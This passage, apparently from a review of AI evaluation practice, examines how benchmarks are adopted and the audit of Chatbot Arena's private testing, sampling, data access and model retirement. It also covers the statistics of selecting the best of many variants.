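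They also found no significant trend over time. They estimated that concentration fell by about 14% a year for benchmarks and 28% for models, but the range of uncertainty included no change. The affiliations are uncertain too, because a language model inferred them from each author's name and paper.

### Why citations measure attention

Citation counts are a poor measure of how much people rely on a benchmark. A paper adds one citation whether it uses the benchmark, mentions it in passing or criticizes it. A company that chooses a model by its benchmark score may rely heavily on the benchmark without ever citing it.

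Ott and colleagues checked how often papers that cite a benchmark also use it. They picked 20 datasets at random and read 365 of the papers that cited them. Only a small fraction reported any result on the dataset they cited, and 14 of the 365 reported a new record.

Counting citations and asking experts can give very different answers about which benchmarks matter. Cebrian and his co-authors compared their 20 highest-scoring benchmarks with the core tasks of HELM, a collection of tests that Stanford researchers selected for breadth. Three benchmarks appeared on both lists: MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. HELM had different aims, so the small overlap does not show that the other 17 were bad.

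### Code quality and author prominence in safety benchmarks

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether researchers adopt better benchmarks. They looked for every benchmark paper on three weaknesses of language models: prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text hijack the model; jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model past its safeguards; and hallucination, in which the model makes things up. Their search covered the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 1 November 2024 and found 31 benchmarks, 27 with public repositories. Their control group was 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce benchmarks.

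The study measured adoption mainly by citation density, the number of citations a paper receives per day, excluding self-citations. It assessed quality by examining the benchmarks' code. Software tools scored the code's style, complexity and ease of maintenance, and two researchers tried to run every repository, with a limit of four hours for each. Of the 31 benchmarks, twelve ran without changes, nine ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven had no code to run.

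| Factor | Relation to citation density |
|---|---|
| Highest h-index among the authors | Rank correlation of 0.71 |
| Runnable code, compared with no accessible code | Higher density (p = 0.004) |
| Code style (Pylint score) | No significant correlation |
| Maintainability of the code | No significant correlation |
| Publication at a leading conference, another conference or neither | Not significant (p = 0.072) |
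| Region of the world | Not significant (p = 0.152) |
| Involvement of a company | Not significant (p = 0.834) |

An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmarks were in exactly the same order by h-index as by citation density, so 0.71 is strong. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect.

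Benchmarks by prominent authors were more popular, but an author's h-index had no significant correlation with any of the code measures. Better code therefore can't explain their popularity, though better questions, data or contacts might. Chu and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of an author's reputation from that of the work's quality. A benchmark's popularity probably did little to raise its author's h-index, because one paper can add at most one point.

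Separating these factors requires a regression, a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. Chu and colleagues tried one with eight factors, but they had fewer than the roughly 80 benchmarks that the usual rule of ten observations per factor requires. The result was unstable. A high author h-index appeared to raise a benchmark's citations, while a high author citation count appeared to lower them, although both measure prominence. Chu and colleagues treat the regression as exploratory and draw no conclusions from it.

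Researchers could have had a moderate preference for well-written code even though Chu and colleagues found no link with code quality. With 27 repositories, a correlation has to exceed about 0.38 to be significant in a single test, and Chu and colleagues applied a stricter standard because they ran many tests.

The paper calculates that it had enough data to find medium-sized effects, but the calculations concern the comparison between benchmark papers and the control group. The paper measured those differences with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random benchmark paper scores higher than a random control paper minus the chance of the reverse. Benchmark papers had somewhat better code style (0.28) and more GitHub stars (0.35), but hardly differed in citation density (0.11).

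The study also found that benchmarks with runnable code had more citations than those with no accessible code. It found no significant difference between benchmarks whose code ran and those whose code did not, but only three benchmarks were in the latter group, so it was very unlikely to detect one. People may be citing benchmarks because their code was released, whether or not it runs.

Publication status and affiliation might also matter more than these results suggest. A p-value of 0.072 from 31 papers does not rule out an effect of publishing at a leading conference. Ott and colleagues found some evidence that affiliation matters when they compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results from 2018. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones (p = 0.024). But they tested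 seven attributes, and a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value of about 0.007.

A clearer difference in the same comparison was that seven of the 20 popular datasets had their own leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did (p = 0.002). The leaderboards may have attracted users, or the teams that built them may have put more work into everything else too.

Even a much larger version of the safety study would not settle the main question, because a benchmark can use badly chosen questions whether or not its code is well written. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions a benchmark must meet before its scores can support conclusions about new examples of the same problem. The test data must be independent of the models, fairly sampled from the problem, and large enough. Researchers could rate benchmarks on these conditions and compare the ratings with adoption,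 but none of the studies above did so.

### The case for shared benchmarks

Researchers can have good reasons to use the same few benchmarks. Koch and colleagues point out that when wealthy institutions pay to collect and label the data, researchers with less money can take part. An agreed score also lets a field judge new work faster than peer review can.

Researchers who work with satellite images have not agreed on a shared set of benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on general-purpose models that people adapt for tasks such as mapping crops or floods. The papers used 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13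 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Corley and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which model is best, because too few of the models have been tested on the same benchmarks.

The Gini coefficient for these benchmarks was 0.51, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found for the median task. The coefficient measures how unevenly people use the items on a list, and it depends little on how long the list is. If the list doubled in length because each benchmark was matched by a new one with equal use, the leader's share would halve but the Gini would barely change. A high Gini therefore doesn't show by itself that a few benchmarks dominate.

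Some of the spread is reasonable, since a model that maps crops and one that detects buildings need different tests. But results also differed between papers that used the same test. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, using the same general method. The median gap was 0.1 points, but 47 cases differed by at least 5 points, and 18 of those by at least 10. On a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, one paper reported a score of 30.1 for a model called CROMA and another reported 62.2.

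A shared benchmark is not enough if everyone runs it differently, and two papers that name the same benchmark may have run different code. Chu and colleagues saw how this can happen when their two testers, working separately, repaired the same broken safety benchmarks in different ways.

Corley and colleagues want researchers in their field to agree on a small core of benchmarks and to run them with a shared program. They accept the risk that developers would tune their models to the core and neglect everything else, and propose updating it regularly and adding tests on places and dates that developers have not seen. They also warn that the most popular benchmarks are not necessarily the right ones for the core, and want model developers, benchmark maintainers and map users to choose together.

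## The audit of private testing and data access on Chatbot Arena

Unlike a fixed benchmark, Arena gives providers not only scores but also data about what users ask and which answers win. Providers whose models appear in more battles get more of this data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined how Arena divided its battles among providers, how many unreleased models each provider tested, and which models Arena stopped showing. They concluded that its practices favoured a handful of large companies. Arena rejected several of their claims but confirmed that it shows the best models more often.

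### Who ran the audit, and on what data

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, or its research arm. The paper discloses that Cohere competes on Arena. A ninth author had a post at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on Arena. The study began after Cohere submitted a model called Aya Expanse and suspected that Arena was showing it too rarely. Cohere asked Arena about this in November 2024 and learned in those discussions that some providers were testing several private variants at once.

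The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Cohere may be losing out from the practices it criticizes, which gave the authors a motive to find fault. They also had evidence that a neutral outsider would lack, because Arena shares some battle records with model providers such as Cohere and sends prompts directly to their models.

The paper describes its coverage as 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. These totals come from several datasets, which support different claims:

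- Nearly 2 million battle records, starting in April 2023, show how the mix of languages changed. Most contain no prompts or answers, only the models' names, the winner and a few labels.
- About 14,300 rows from old leaderboard tables, from January 2024 to April 2025, give the scores and battle counts of the 243 public models.
- Cohere's own logs contain 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, which show how often users repeat prompts.
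- A script collected 5,864 battles from Arena's website between January and March 2025.

Cohere's logs include three of its own private variants, but only the last dataset contains other companies' private variants, because Arena had removed them from the records it released. The paper's most striking claims, about private testing and sampling rates, therefore rest on fewer than 6,000 battles rather than 2 million.

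### How the audit identified private variants

The script opened Arena in a browser, started a battle and asked both models "Who are you?" and sometimes also who had trained them. It then asked a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the rankings. The script also recorded each model's name on Arena, which for a private variant was a codename such as "kronus" or "goose". Singh and colleagues then matched the codename to the company the model had named.

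The audit found 27 private variants from Meta on the main text leaderboard, all in the months before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google had ten, Amazon seven and Cohere four, and no other provider had more than two. A smaller scrape of the vision leaderboard found another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. None of the variants the researchers could identify came from an academic laboratory, but they could not match 14 codenames to anyone.

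A model's answer about its own origin is not always reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers reassigned them by their codenames. A model that another company had built from Llama might also name Meta. The amount of evidence varied between variants, with 73 answers linking "kronus" to Meta but only one each for "unicorn-engine-4" and "unicorn-engine-7". Without the seven "unicorn-engine" variants, each of which had at most four such answers, Meta still has 20 variants, twice as many as Google.

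Arena has not disputed the count. In a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, it confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4, as it had for many other providers. The version of the audit that Singh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, keeps the number 27 in its abstract but no longer names Meta there. It adds that the provider then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard. (That model differed from the one Meta released for download.)

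Meta's lead over other companies in private testing is less certain than the count of its own tests. The scrape covered the run-up to a big Meta launch, and a different three months might have put another company first. Private testing was also common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

### Which models appeared most often

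A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. For each provider, Singh and colleagues recorded the highest rate that any of its models reached on a day with at least 100 scraped battles. The table shows some of these highest rates.

| Provider | Model | Battles with the model | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "enigma", a private variant | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
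| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | "anonymous-test", a private variant | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | "gaia", a private variant | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 23 of 182 | 12.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | "margherita-plain", a private variant | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

The samples are small, so GPT-4.5's rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Taking the highest rate also favours providers with many models, since each model on each day is another chance to get a high rate by luck. (The audit makes the same criticism of providers who test many variants and publish the best.) But neither problem comes close to explaining a tenfold gap.

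A model's peak daily share of battles is a poor guide to its share on a typical day, and high rates did not always go to large companies' proprietary models. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small open model, reached 12.6%, while Claude 3 Opus, an older proprietary model from Anthropic, never passed 1.7% on qualifying days. Arena gave extra weight to new models and to the top ten, which explains much of the pattern but not all of it, because Reka's variant was also unreleased and appeared in only 3.3% of battles.

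Private variants could take a large share of the places in battles, leaving fewer for public models. On 31 January 2025, "enigma" and another Google variant, "goblin", filled 88 of the 304 places in the 152 scraped battles, or 29%.

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues had proposed a different way to choose battles, which picks each pair of models with a probability proportional to

√(σ²/n) − √(σ²/(n + 1))

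Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and σ² is the variance of its estimated win rate. The expression is how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about which model wins. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes gets about 31 times as many new battles as one with 1,000. A well-tested leader would therefore appear less often over time, unless its results were unusually variable. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using this rule.

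LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that Arena shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience. This is a reasonable goal for a website that depends on volunteers, who may not return if they keep getting bad answers. The practice also means that a model gets more battles when it ranks highly.

### What providers get from battles

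Singh and colleagues used the battle counts in the old leaderboard tables to estimate how much of Arena's data each provider had received. They put OpenAI's share at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models another 8.9%, which left 61.4% for proprietary models. The NeurIPS abstract repeats the figures for the top two providers, without naming them, and for the open-weight models.

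These percentages are shares of the places in battles, and each battle has two places, one for each model. If OpenAI's models had never been paired with each other, a 20.4% share of places would put them in 40.8% of battles. OpenAI could therefore have seen up to about two in five prompts, and Google could have seen many of the same ones.

The gap looks smaller for individual models. If the 119 models outside the two open groups were all proprietary, each received 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one. OpenAI and Google received so much data partly because they entered so many models. Google had 15 public models in the scraped battles and OpenAI had nine, more than any other provider. The estimates leave out private variants, so they probably understate the shares of the companies that tested the most of them.

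Two providers with the same number of battles may still get different amounts of data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. When someone else hosts the model, its developer has to use public data or ask Arena for a sample. Arena's published policy (LMSYS, 2024) limited these samples to 20% of the votes. Voting takes place on Arena's website, so every provider depends on Arena for the votes.

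Cohere saw the effect of extra variants first-hand. With one variant on Arena, it collected 5.9% of prompts, and with three it collected 19.4%.

A provider with a large sample of one month's prompts already has some of the next month's test questions, because people keep asking the same things. Removing duplicates from Cohere's logs eliminated an average of 20% of the prompts in a month, and 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

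Together, these findings describe a version of the participation feedback loop inside Arena. A provider that enters more variants or ranks higher gets more battles, which bring more prompts and votes. The provider can use these to train a model or decide which variant to release. If that improves its rank, it gets still more battles.

The audit supports the first two steps well. Arena has confirmed that rank affects exposure, and it openly discloses how it uses the data. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations from private tests with providers "to help them improve their models". Singh and colleagues did not observe any provider training on the data, though they think it likely. They also found that providers with more models and more battles tended to have higher scores, but this would happen even if no provider learned from the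 data, because strong companies release many models and Arena shows strong models more often. Experiments are needed to test whether the data can raise a model's rank.

### How retiring a model can distort the scores

Arena has to retire some models, because companies shut down old ones and votes for a model that nobody uses any more have little value. But a retired model keeps its score and results, and these still affect the scores of the models it faced.

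Singh and colleagues found 47 models listed as retired in Arena's public code. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The paper describes all 205 as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena had cut their sampling rates to almost nothing without telling the providers.

The paper's own percentages suggest that 205 is too high for silent retirements. Counting both announced and silent retirements, Arena had retired 80% of 119 proprietary models, 87.8% of 83 open-weight models and 89% of 41 fully open-source models. These add up to about 205, so that figure seems to include the announced retirements. The paper also reports that open models made up 64% of the silent retirements. About 108 open models had been silently retired, which implies a total of roughly 170, still more than three times the number of retirements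 Arena had listed.

Arena retired open models only slightly more often than proprietary ones. If Arena had retired open models at the proprietary rate of 80%, about ten more would have stayed. The comparison doesn't adjust for how old or how good the models were, so it cannot show that Arena treated similar models differently. The difference in disclosure was larger, as Arena had listed 30% of proprietary models as retired but only 2.4% of open-weight ones.

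Retiring models does the most damage when the prompts change afterwards, as a simulation in the paper shows. The simulation has four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. Battles mostly use the first task at the start and the second later on.

Suppose only B and D compete, with one task per phase and the same number of battles in each. In the first phase D wins 10% of battles, which puts it 382 points behind B on the Arena scale. In the second it wins 80%, which alone would put it 241 points ahead. Over both phases D wins 45% and finishes 35 points behind. If Arena retires D after the first phase, D stays 382 points behind, even though it would win 80% of battles in the second.

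The other models' scores change too. In the full simulation, B and C usually lose to D on the second task, so their scores rise when D's retirement removes those losses. A usually beats D on that task, so its score falls without those wins. The order of the remaining models changes even though no voter has made a mistake.

Singh and colleagues invented these win rates and chose large reversals. Real models that do well on one kind of prompt tend to do well on others, so the effect on Arena is probably smaller. The mix of prompts did change, however. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. (The public records stop in August 2024, so the later figures rely on battles that involved Cohere's models.) An old model that was good at Russian would have a score based mainly on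 English prompts.

The paper also simulates what happens when retirements leave groups of models with few or no battles between them, and finds that some models end up in the wrong order. It doesn't show that this happened on Arena. To find out how much retirement affected the real rankings, someone would have to bring back a few dozen retired models and collect new votes on them.

### Disagreements over definitions and facts

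LMArena and the audit roughly agree on how much data open models received, but differ on which models to call open. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the activity on its leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9% in late April 2025. The lower figure counts only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama and Gemma. The audit's figures for open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open-source models (8.9%) add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

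The charge that Arena had an "unstated policy" is partly about wording too, but old documents show that private testing was public policy, while testing many variants in parallel was not. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. A May 2024 version of those rules does let providers test models anonymously and receive the results privately, as LMSYS stated at the time, but it doesn't mention testing several variants at once. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would explicitly allow this for all providers.

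Arena answered the charge that it favoured large companies by saying that any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, as long as there was capacity, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they built more. As evidence, it cited nine pre-release tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The audit had found six variants from Cohere and three from OpenAI, counting the image leaderboard, so its counts are fairly close to Arena's.

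However, Cohere says it had never tested a private variant before this study and submitted its variants to measure the benefits of doing so. The nine tests show that a company that knew about private testing could get access, but not that every company knew. The lack of variants from academic laboratories is weak evidence of exclusion, since those laboratories build fewer models. The rules also left Arena a lot of discretion. LMSYS described its decisions about which models to add as "rather ad-hoc" and based on perceived public interest. To settle who could get access, Arena would have to publish who asked for private tests and whom it turned away.

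Both sides accept that sampling was unequal, but they disagree about whether it broke Arena's rules. Singh and colleagues write that a policy from December 2024 committed Arena to a consistent sampling rate across models. Elsewhere they cite the same policy for the extra weight Arena gave to new models. LMArena maintained that the policy described how it chose models for battles. If the policy included both a general rule and an exception for new models, Arena may have followed it and still produced the gaps in the table above.

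The exchange over selective disclosure was the most confusing because each side answered a slightly different question. Arena first responded that a provider couldn't simply report its highest test score, since Arena publishes only the released model's score. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that this missed the point, because a provider can test dozens of variants, see all their scores, and then release the one that did best. The published score belongs to the released model, but the public never learns about the other variants.

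In its longer reply, LMArena defended private testing as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help providers find their best models. It also argued that private testing raises a score by much less than the audit claims. The size of that gain is a factual question, but the two sides used different simulations and got different answers.

### The five recommendations and Arena's current policy

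Singh and colleagues ended with five recommendations. The table compares them with what Arena promised in its 2025 reply and with Arena's current policy.

| Recommendation | Promise in 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, with no option to withdraw them | Mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models were in parallel testing | Only the provider gets the results of private tests. A released model's score is "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes |
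| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per provider | State openly that all providers may test several | Providers may test several, and the only limit is Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, such as the bottom 30% of each | None | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper rivals, with no equal shares |
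| Give more battles to pairs whose results are uncertain | None | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and the experience of users |
| List every retired model | Mark retired models clearly | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

The last recommendation is the only one Arena clearly adopted. A mid-2025 revision of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, set 15 June 2025 as the start of the public list. The same revision added the promised sentence that all providers may test multiple variants, which made the practice official but did not limit it.

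The "preliminary" label appeared on 18 September 2025, according to Arena's changelog. It covers any model that a provider tested anonymously and then released, whereas the original promise covered only those from launches where more than ten were tested. But the policy no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough. Fresh votes help if a variant did well in testing because it was lucky, since its score should fall as they come in. But if the provider picked it because it suited Arena's voters better than the other variants did, new votes from the same kind of voters will confirm its score, and the other variants will remain unknown.

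Arena changed how it weights votes more than how it samples models. In July 2025 it introduced an improved version of its reweighting, which it reported made confidence intervals wider and produced more ties. In its current policy, Arena asserts that this reweighting keeps scores unbiased however it chooses the models. But reweighting cannot supply a retired model's missing battles on new kinds of prompts. It also doesn't address unequal access to data, because a provider still receives every prompt that Arena sends to its models, however the votes are weighted.

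Arena's policy on sampling has become vaguer. The version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of an adjustment. The current version omits the example but keeps the exception for user experience, so Arena can still show leading models more often.

The current policy limits total private testing. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and fill up to 40% of all places across battles. The limit applies to all providers together, so one company could use most of it.

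A company can now launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before making it generally available, but it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

Outsiders may find it harder to repeat the audit than they would have expected in 2025. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised that from 1 July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, along with the models' names. In both 2026 versions, it promises only "a fraction" of the data. Even a full release of those votes would not have shown how many private variants a provider had tested. Willison had asked for a footnote next to the top model giving the number of variants its maker tried and the scores of those it did not release. The current policy requires neither disclosure, so anyone who wants a count would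 have to prompt the models to identify themselves, as Singh and colleagues did.

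## Experiments on testing many variants and training on leaderboard data

Private testing lets a provider choose among variants and collect data about what voters like, both of which could help it climb Arena's ranking. Arena and its critics have argued mostly about the effect of choosing among variants. Their estimates of how much this adds to a score range from about 11 points to 100 or more, largely because they measured different effects. Some of the gain is luck and fades as new votes arrive, while the rest comes from real differences between variants and lasts.

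### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and each test gives it either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. Single tests then average 1200. A provider that tests two identical copies and keeps the better score gets 1210 three times out of four, so the score it keeps averages 1205. With ten copies, it almost always gets 1210, although the model hasn't improved.

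Singh and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any scores that vary by chance. Let F(x) be the chance that one score is x or lower. The best of N independent scores is x or lower only if all N of them are, which has a chance of F(x)^N. The expected gain from keeping the best score is then

E[best of N] − E[one score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the gain is positive unless every test gives the same score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for benchmarks that developers consult repeatedly while adjusting their systems.

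If the errors follow a bell curve, the gain is their standard deviation multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with N. The factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. For identical variants, the relevant standard deviation is the standard error of an Arena score, which is about 347/√n after n votes in evenly matched battles. (This fits Arena's published margins. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes in late November 2026, for which the formula gives a 95% margin of ±10, the same as Arena's.)

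After 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case because they replace 2.25 with √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants, and this approximation is too high when N is this small. LMArena estimates about 11 points for the same case, so the two sides roughly agree on the effect of luck alone.

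Fourteen points of luck would still move a model four or five places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-place model on Arena had only a 58% win rate against the one in 20th, which corresponds to about 56 points over 19 places, or three points a place. The effect is larger when a model has fewer votes. Under its current policy, Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes, when the standard error is 11 points and the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would be rated 25 points too high.

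### Variants that really differ

Providers usually test variants with different training data or settings, not 50 copies of the same model, and voters will like some variants more than others. Suppose the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. With unlimited votes, a provider could find the best of ten for certain, and that variant would be about 46 points above the average one. New votes would not remove this advantage, because voters really do prefer the chosen variant.

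With 3,000 votes per variant, the provider sometimes picks the wrong one, but too rarely to matter much. The table compares identical variants with variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 30.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Different variants: lasting gain | Different variants: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 2 |
| 20 | 12 | 55 | 2 |
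| 50 | 14 | 66 | 3 |

Chance adds little in the last column because it seldom decides which variant comes first. The total gain splits between real differences and chance in proportion to their variances, which are 900 (30²) and about 40 (6.3²).

LMArena argues that any sizeable boost must come from real improvements to the model. But voters may prefer a variant for reasons that have little to do with how capable it is.

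Singh and colleagues write that a provider often finishes developing a model with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on Arena can influence which one it chooses. Nobody has measured how much of the variance in the candidates' scores comes from general quality and how much comes from traits that please only Arena's voters, such as a certain tone. If the split were even, the best of ten candidates would owe about half of its 45 lasting points to each.

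Testing many variants also raises a question of fairness. A provider that tests one variant gets an average result for its models, while one that tests ten gets close to its best result. The gap between their public scores would overstate the difference in what they can build.

### The dispute over the simulation

The most contested number in the debate comes from a simulation. Singh and colleagues gave a family of variants an average true score of 1200 and recorded the best score a provider would find as it tested more of them, up to 50. The revised paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

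The gain is the standard deviation multiplied by a known factor, so a gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27. The 100-point gain is probably left over from an earlier version, because LMArena was responding to a claim of "100+ points". The abstract that Singh and colleagues published at NeurIPS gives neither gain.

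LMArena objected that the original plot was unrelated to Arena's data. It argued that the simulation drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrary variance, and that this variance determined the answer. The criticism is fair, and it applies to the 50-point figure too. But LMArena says its own 11-point effect "diminishes to zero" with fresh votes, which means the effect can only be luck. Its estimate therefore assumes there are no real differences between variants, which is also a choice and a less realistic one.

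Another simulation in the paper compares two families of models. One family's variants are slightly weaker on average, but its provider tests several and publishes the best, which ranks above the single model submitted from the stronger family. This can happen, but how often depends on the same unknown spread.

Arena has the data to settle the question. It could calculate how much scores differ among variants from the same launch, subtract the part due to chance, and publish the result without naming any provider.

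Some of the evidence about what providers do is circumstantial. Singh and colleagues note that an experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. They think it unlikely that Google could have led twice in a week without testing several variants at once. The dates suggest that Google had more than one version nearly ready, but they don't show how many points it gained by choosing between them.

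### The experiment with identical checkpoints

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles text and images, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. They used only two to avoid taking up more of the volunteers' time. They also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been finalists in Cohere's internal testing, and each was slightly better on some benchmarks.

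| Pair | Scores | Gap | 95% margin on the gap | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1069 and 1052 | 17 | about ±30 | 4 |
| Different variants | 1097 and 1059 | 38 | about ±34 | 9 |

The margins on the gaps combine the paper's confidence intervals for each score, assuming independent errors. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within its margin. Two copies of one model would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The intervals are wide because the copies had few votes. By the formula above, a margin of about 21 points on a score corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes.

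LMArena made the same point in its reply. It complained that the first version of the paper had left out the intervals, which it had shared with the researchers. It also gave slightly different scores, 1069 and 1054, and concluded that there was no evidence the rankings would differ. But the ranks by score alone did differ, since four models scored between the two copies. A gap due entirely to chance supports the experiment's point, because it shows that a provider could gain several places by publishing the luckier score.

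A provider that published 1069 would overstate its model's score by eight or nine points, not the full 17 points between the two results, because the best estimate of the true score is their average, about 1060. Singh and colleagues call the experiment a very conservative lower bound on the benefit of multiple submissions. One pair of scores can't establish a lower bound, since another pair of copies might easily have received equal scores.

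The gap between the different variants is slightly larger than its margin of error, even though the two confidence intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap slightly when the difference between the scores is still significant. Voters therefore probably preferred one of the variants, but this is not certain. The paper describes the scores as the "extreme ends" of those the two models obtained. If the researchers picked the two scores furthest apart, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

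Taken at face value, a 38-point gap implies a true standard deviation of about 24 points after removing variation due to chance. This is close to the 27 points used for the simulation's smaller figure and well below the 65 used for the larger one. But the estimate comes from a single pair of models made by one company, so the true value could be much smaller or larger.

### What the "provisional" mark corrects

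The "provisional" mark, which Arena now calls "preliminary", addresses the luck that can raise a chosen model's score. Before promising the mark, LMArena had announced models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a launch score could rest entirely on the votes the provider had used to choose the model.

Fresh votes correct a lucky score faster if the old votes are discarded. Suppose a provider picks the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, and the winner's score is 14 points too high. If Arena discards those votes at launch, this error disappears immediately, leaving only ordinary random error. If it keeps them, the 2,000 fresh votes that LMArena originally promised reduce the error only to about 9 points, because three-fifths of the votes still come from the lucky sample. Reducing the error to 1.4 points would take about another 25,000 votes.

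Hays and colleagues state that providers can't benefit from lucky private tests as long as the votes from those tests don't count towards the public ranking. Arena's policy doesn't commit it to discarding those votes, but it is able to do so, since it has recalculated scores from a later start date at least once. According to its changelog, in an update on 12 July 2026 Arena began counting only votes from 1 July onwards in Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards. Arena gave no reason in the entry.

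Fresh votes make much less difference when the variants really differ. In the example with a standard deviation of 30, the best of ten would lose about 2 points and keep the other 45.

The policy also lets a provider withdraw an unreleased model at any time, whereas Arena will not pause or stop the test of a public model and publishes the score when the test is done. Arena presents private testing as a more open version of what AI companies already do when they test many variations behind closed doors before a release. The voting is more open, since anyone can take part, but the results are not.

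### How older competitions dealt with repeated submissions

Machine-learning competitions faced a similar problem before language models were common. On sites such as Kaggle, which has hosted competitions since 2010, participants submit predictions for a set of examples whose correct answers are hidden. A public leaderboard shows their scores during the competition, but the organizers choose the winner using a separate set of examples that was not used for the public scores. Participants who adjusted their models to the public scores often drop in the final ranking.

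Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, shows how far a participant could take this without building a model at all. The attack works on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit random answers. By luck, about half of the submissions score slightly above 50%.
2. Keep those, and reverse every answer in the others, so that they too are slightly better than chance.
3. Combine them by taking the majority answer to each question.

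A typical submission after the second step is right about 51.3% of the time, which is almost useless alone. But the small advantages add up, and within 1,000 submissions the combined answers score about 80% on the leaderboard. They would still score 50% on new questions, because the improvement comes from what the scores gradually revealed about the leaderboard's answers.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. It shows a participant a new score only if it beats that participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score. Most random submissions then produce no feedback, so there is little to combine. Zheng simplified the method to showing each participant's best score so far, rounded to a fixed precision, and proved that its error is at most about

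(M log k / n)^(1/3)

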